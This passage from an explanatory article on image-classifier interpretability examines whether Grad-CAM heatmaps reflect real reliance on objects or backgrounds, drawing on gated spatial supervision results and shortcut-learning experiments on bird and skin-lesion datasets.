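The deletion score comes from adding noise to the image, starting where the heatmap is brightest, and tracking how quickly the network's output changes. A lower score means the highlighted regions mattered more. The score fell for the correct targets and rose for the misleading ones. A heatmap in the corner could look as tidy as one around the crack tip, but this test showed that the network depended less on the region highlighted in the corner. The test still uses the heatmap to choose which regions to change, but the score is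 based on the network's output.

### Keeping the heatmap out of the loss

Another approach is to train the network with the object's location but no heatmap in the loss, and see whether the heatmap improves anyway. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, did this by adding a small layer, called a gate, that produces a number between 0 and 1 for each cell of the last feature maps. The network multiplies the cell's features by this number before it classifies the picture. Training pushes this number towards 1 inside the object's box and towards 0 outside it. The team draws Grad-CAM maps from the features before the gate.

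They measured localisation by drawing boxes around the bright part of each heatmap and counting how often these matched the real box, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ResNet-50 on a test of 200 bird species, the gate raised the score from 0.584 to 0.715, while accuracy stayed at about 75%. Training directly on the heatmap raised the score to 0.769 but lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

Most of the improvement remained when the team trained the gate in the same way but let the classifier bypass it, with a score of 0.683. Training the gate had changed the feature maps themselves. Even boxes taken from other pictures raised the score to 0.619, perhaps because most birds are near the centre.

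The same boxes produced very different heatmaps depending on how the network received them. These results come from an earlier version of the gate's loss:

| Use of the box in training | Accuracy | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0.588 |
| Black out the background | 72.3% | 0.595 |
| Replace the background with noise | 68.0% | 0.593 |
| Crop the picture to the box | 61.8% | 0.592 |
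| Supervise an attention branch | 73.8% | 0.606 |
| Supervise the gate | 75.0% | 0.668 |

Networks trained on images with blacked-out backgrounds had almost no chance to learn which scenery goes with which species, yet their heatmaps were hardly better placed than those of normally trained networks. The localisation score, like IoU, can be low when a network recognises a species by its head alone.

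Keeping the heatmap out of the loss doesn't make it fully independent of the training signal. Grad-CAM's gradients pass backwards through the gate, so the gate's shape can show up in the map. To check for this, Liang and colleagues recomputed the maps with the gate's values held constant, which doesn't change any prediction. On ResNet-50, the score barely changed, from 0.715 to 0.712. On the transformer Swin-T, it fell from 0.896 to 0.256, below the 0.280 from ordinary training, which means the transformer's original heatmaps mostly showed the shape of the gate.

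### Checking the background directly

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better heatmaps meant less dependence on the background. They made a training set of cats and dogs in which the background correlated with the species, and trained networks with boxes as before. About 62% of the heatmap's brightness fell on the marked region when they supervised the heatmap directly, compared with 35% when they used the gate.

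Replacing the background changed about 74% of the predictions in both cases. On pictures that showed only the animal, the networks were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The missing background may itself have caused errors, so the replacement test is better evidence. Without the same test on networks trained the ordinary way, we can't tell whether the boxes reduced the dependence on the background. But the 74% figure shows that the networks were still using it.

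For the bird species, by contrast, the heatmap improved greatly but the background's effect on accuracy changed little or not at all, because both networks already depended mainly on the bird. With noise or blur on the background, accuracy was 72.0% for the gated network and 71.1% for the ordinary one, a difference well within the variation between runs. With noise or blur on the bird, accuracy was 2.1% and 4.8%, respectively.

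Swapping the background shows whether it affects the model's answer, and accuracy on pictures with a reversed cue shows how much harm that does. Both are better evidence than a heatmap. The team also drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, HiResCAM and Score-CAM, and all four showed better localisation on the bird species. They note that this agreement doesn't make the result independent of the heatmap method, because all four are computed from the same feature maps.

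### What stays in the network after a successful fix

A network can also become much more accurate on rare groups while its features remain as focused on the background as before. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) looked for this in networks trained on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions. In the skin photographs, coloured calibration patches appear beside almost half of the harmless lesions and none of the cancers. When the researchers pasted patches beside cancers, a ResNet-18 recognised 37% of them, compared with 57% of cancers without a patch.

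They gave each feature in the network's last layer a spurious score by drawing a Grad-CAM map for that feature alone, keeping the bright part, and measuring what share of it fell on the patch or the background. A score of 1 means that all of the bright part fell there.

| Network and data | Remedy | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Average spurious score before | Average spurious score after |
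|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, skin | Retrain last layer | 37% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | Retrain last layer | 46% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, skin | Retrain last layer | 16% | 76% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | Retrain last layer | 66% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18, skin | Prune the network | 37% | 73% | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 20 to 60 points and left the average spurious score almost unchanged. Pruning, which removes selected connections throughout the network, reached nearly the same accuracy on the skin photographs but cut the score by more than half. The two methods would look very different in the features' heatmaps, although they worked about equally well on the worst group.

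Le and colleagues conclude that retraining the last layer changes how the network combines its features but doesn't remove what it has learned about the spurious cue. We'd expect this, because the earlier layers are frozen. Their result doesn't mean that the decision still depends on the patch, because the average counts every feature equally, even if the new last layer gives it little or no weight. As with the duck on land, the heatmap for the class could therefore improve while the scores for individual features stay the same. The scores also have Grad-CAM's weaknesses, especially for the transformer.

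When the researchers switched off every feature with a spurious score above 0.7, the ones that most clearly highlighted the patch, accuracy on cancers with a pasted patch rose only from 37% to 40%. Many of the remaining features responded to the patch in some pictures and to the lesion in others.

A broader attempt to remove the parts of the network that responded to patches lowered accuracy on cancers without a patch from 57% to about 49%. This suggests that those parts had also helped the network recognise cancer.
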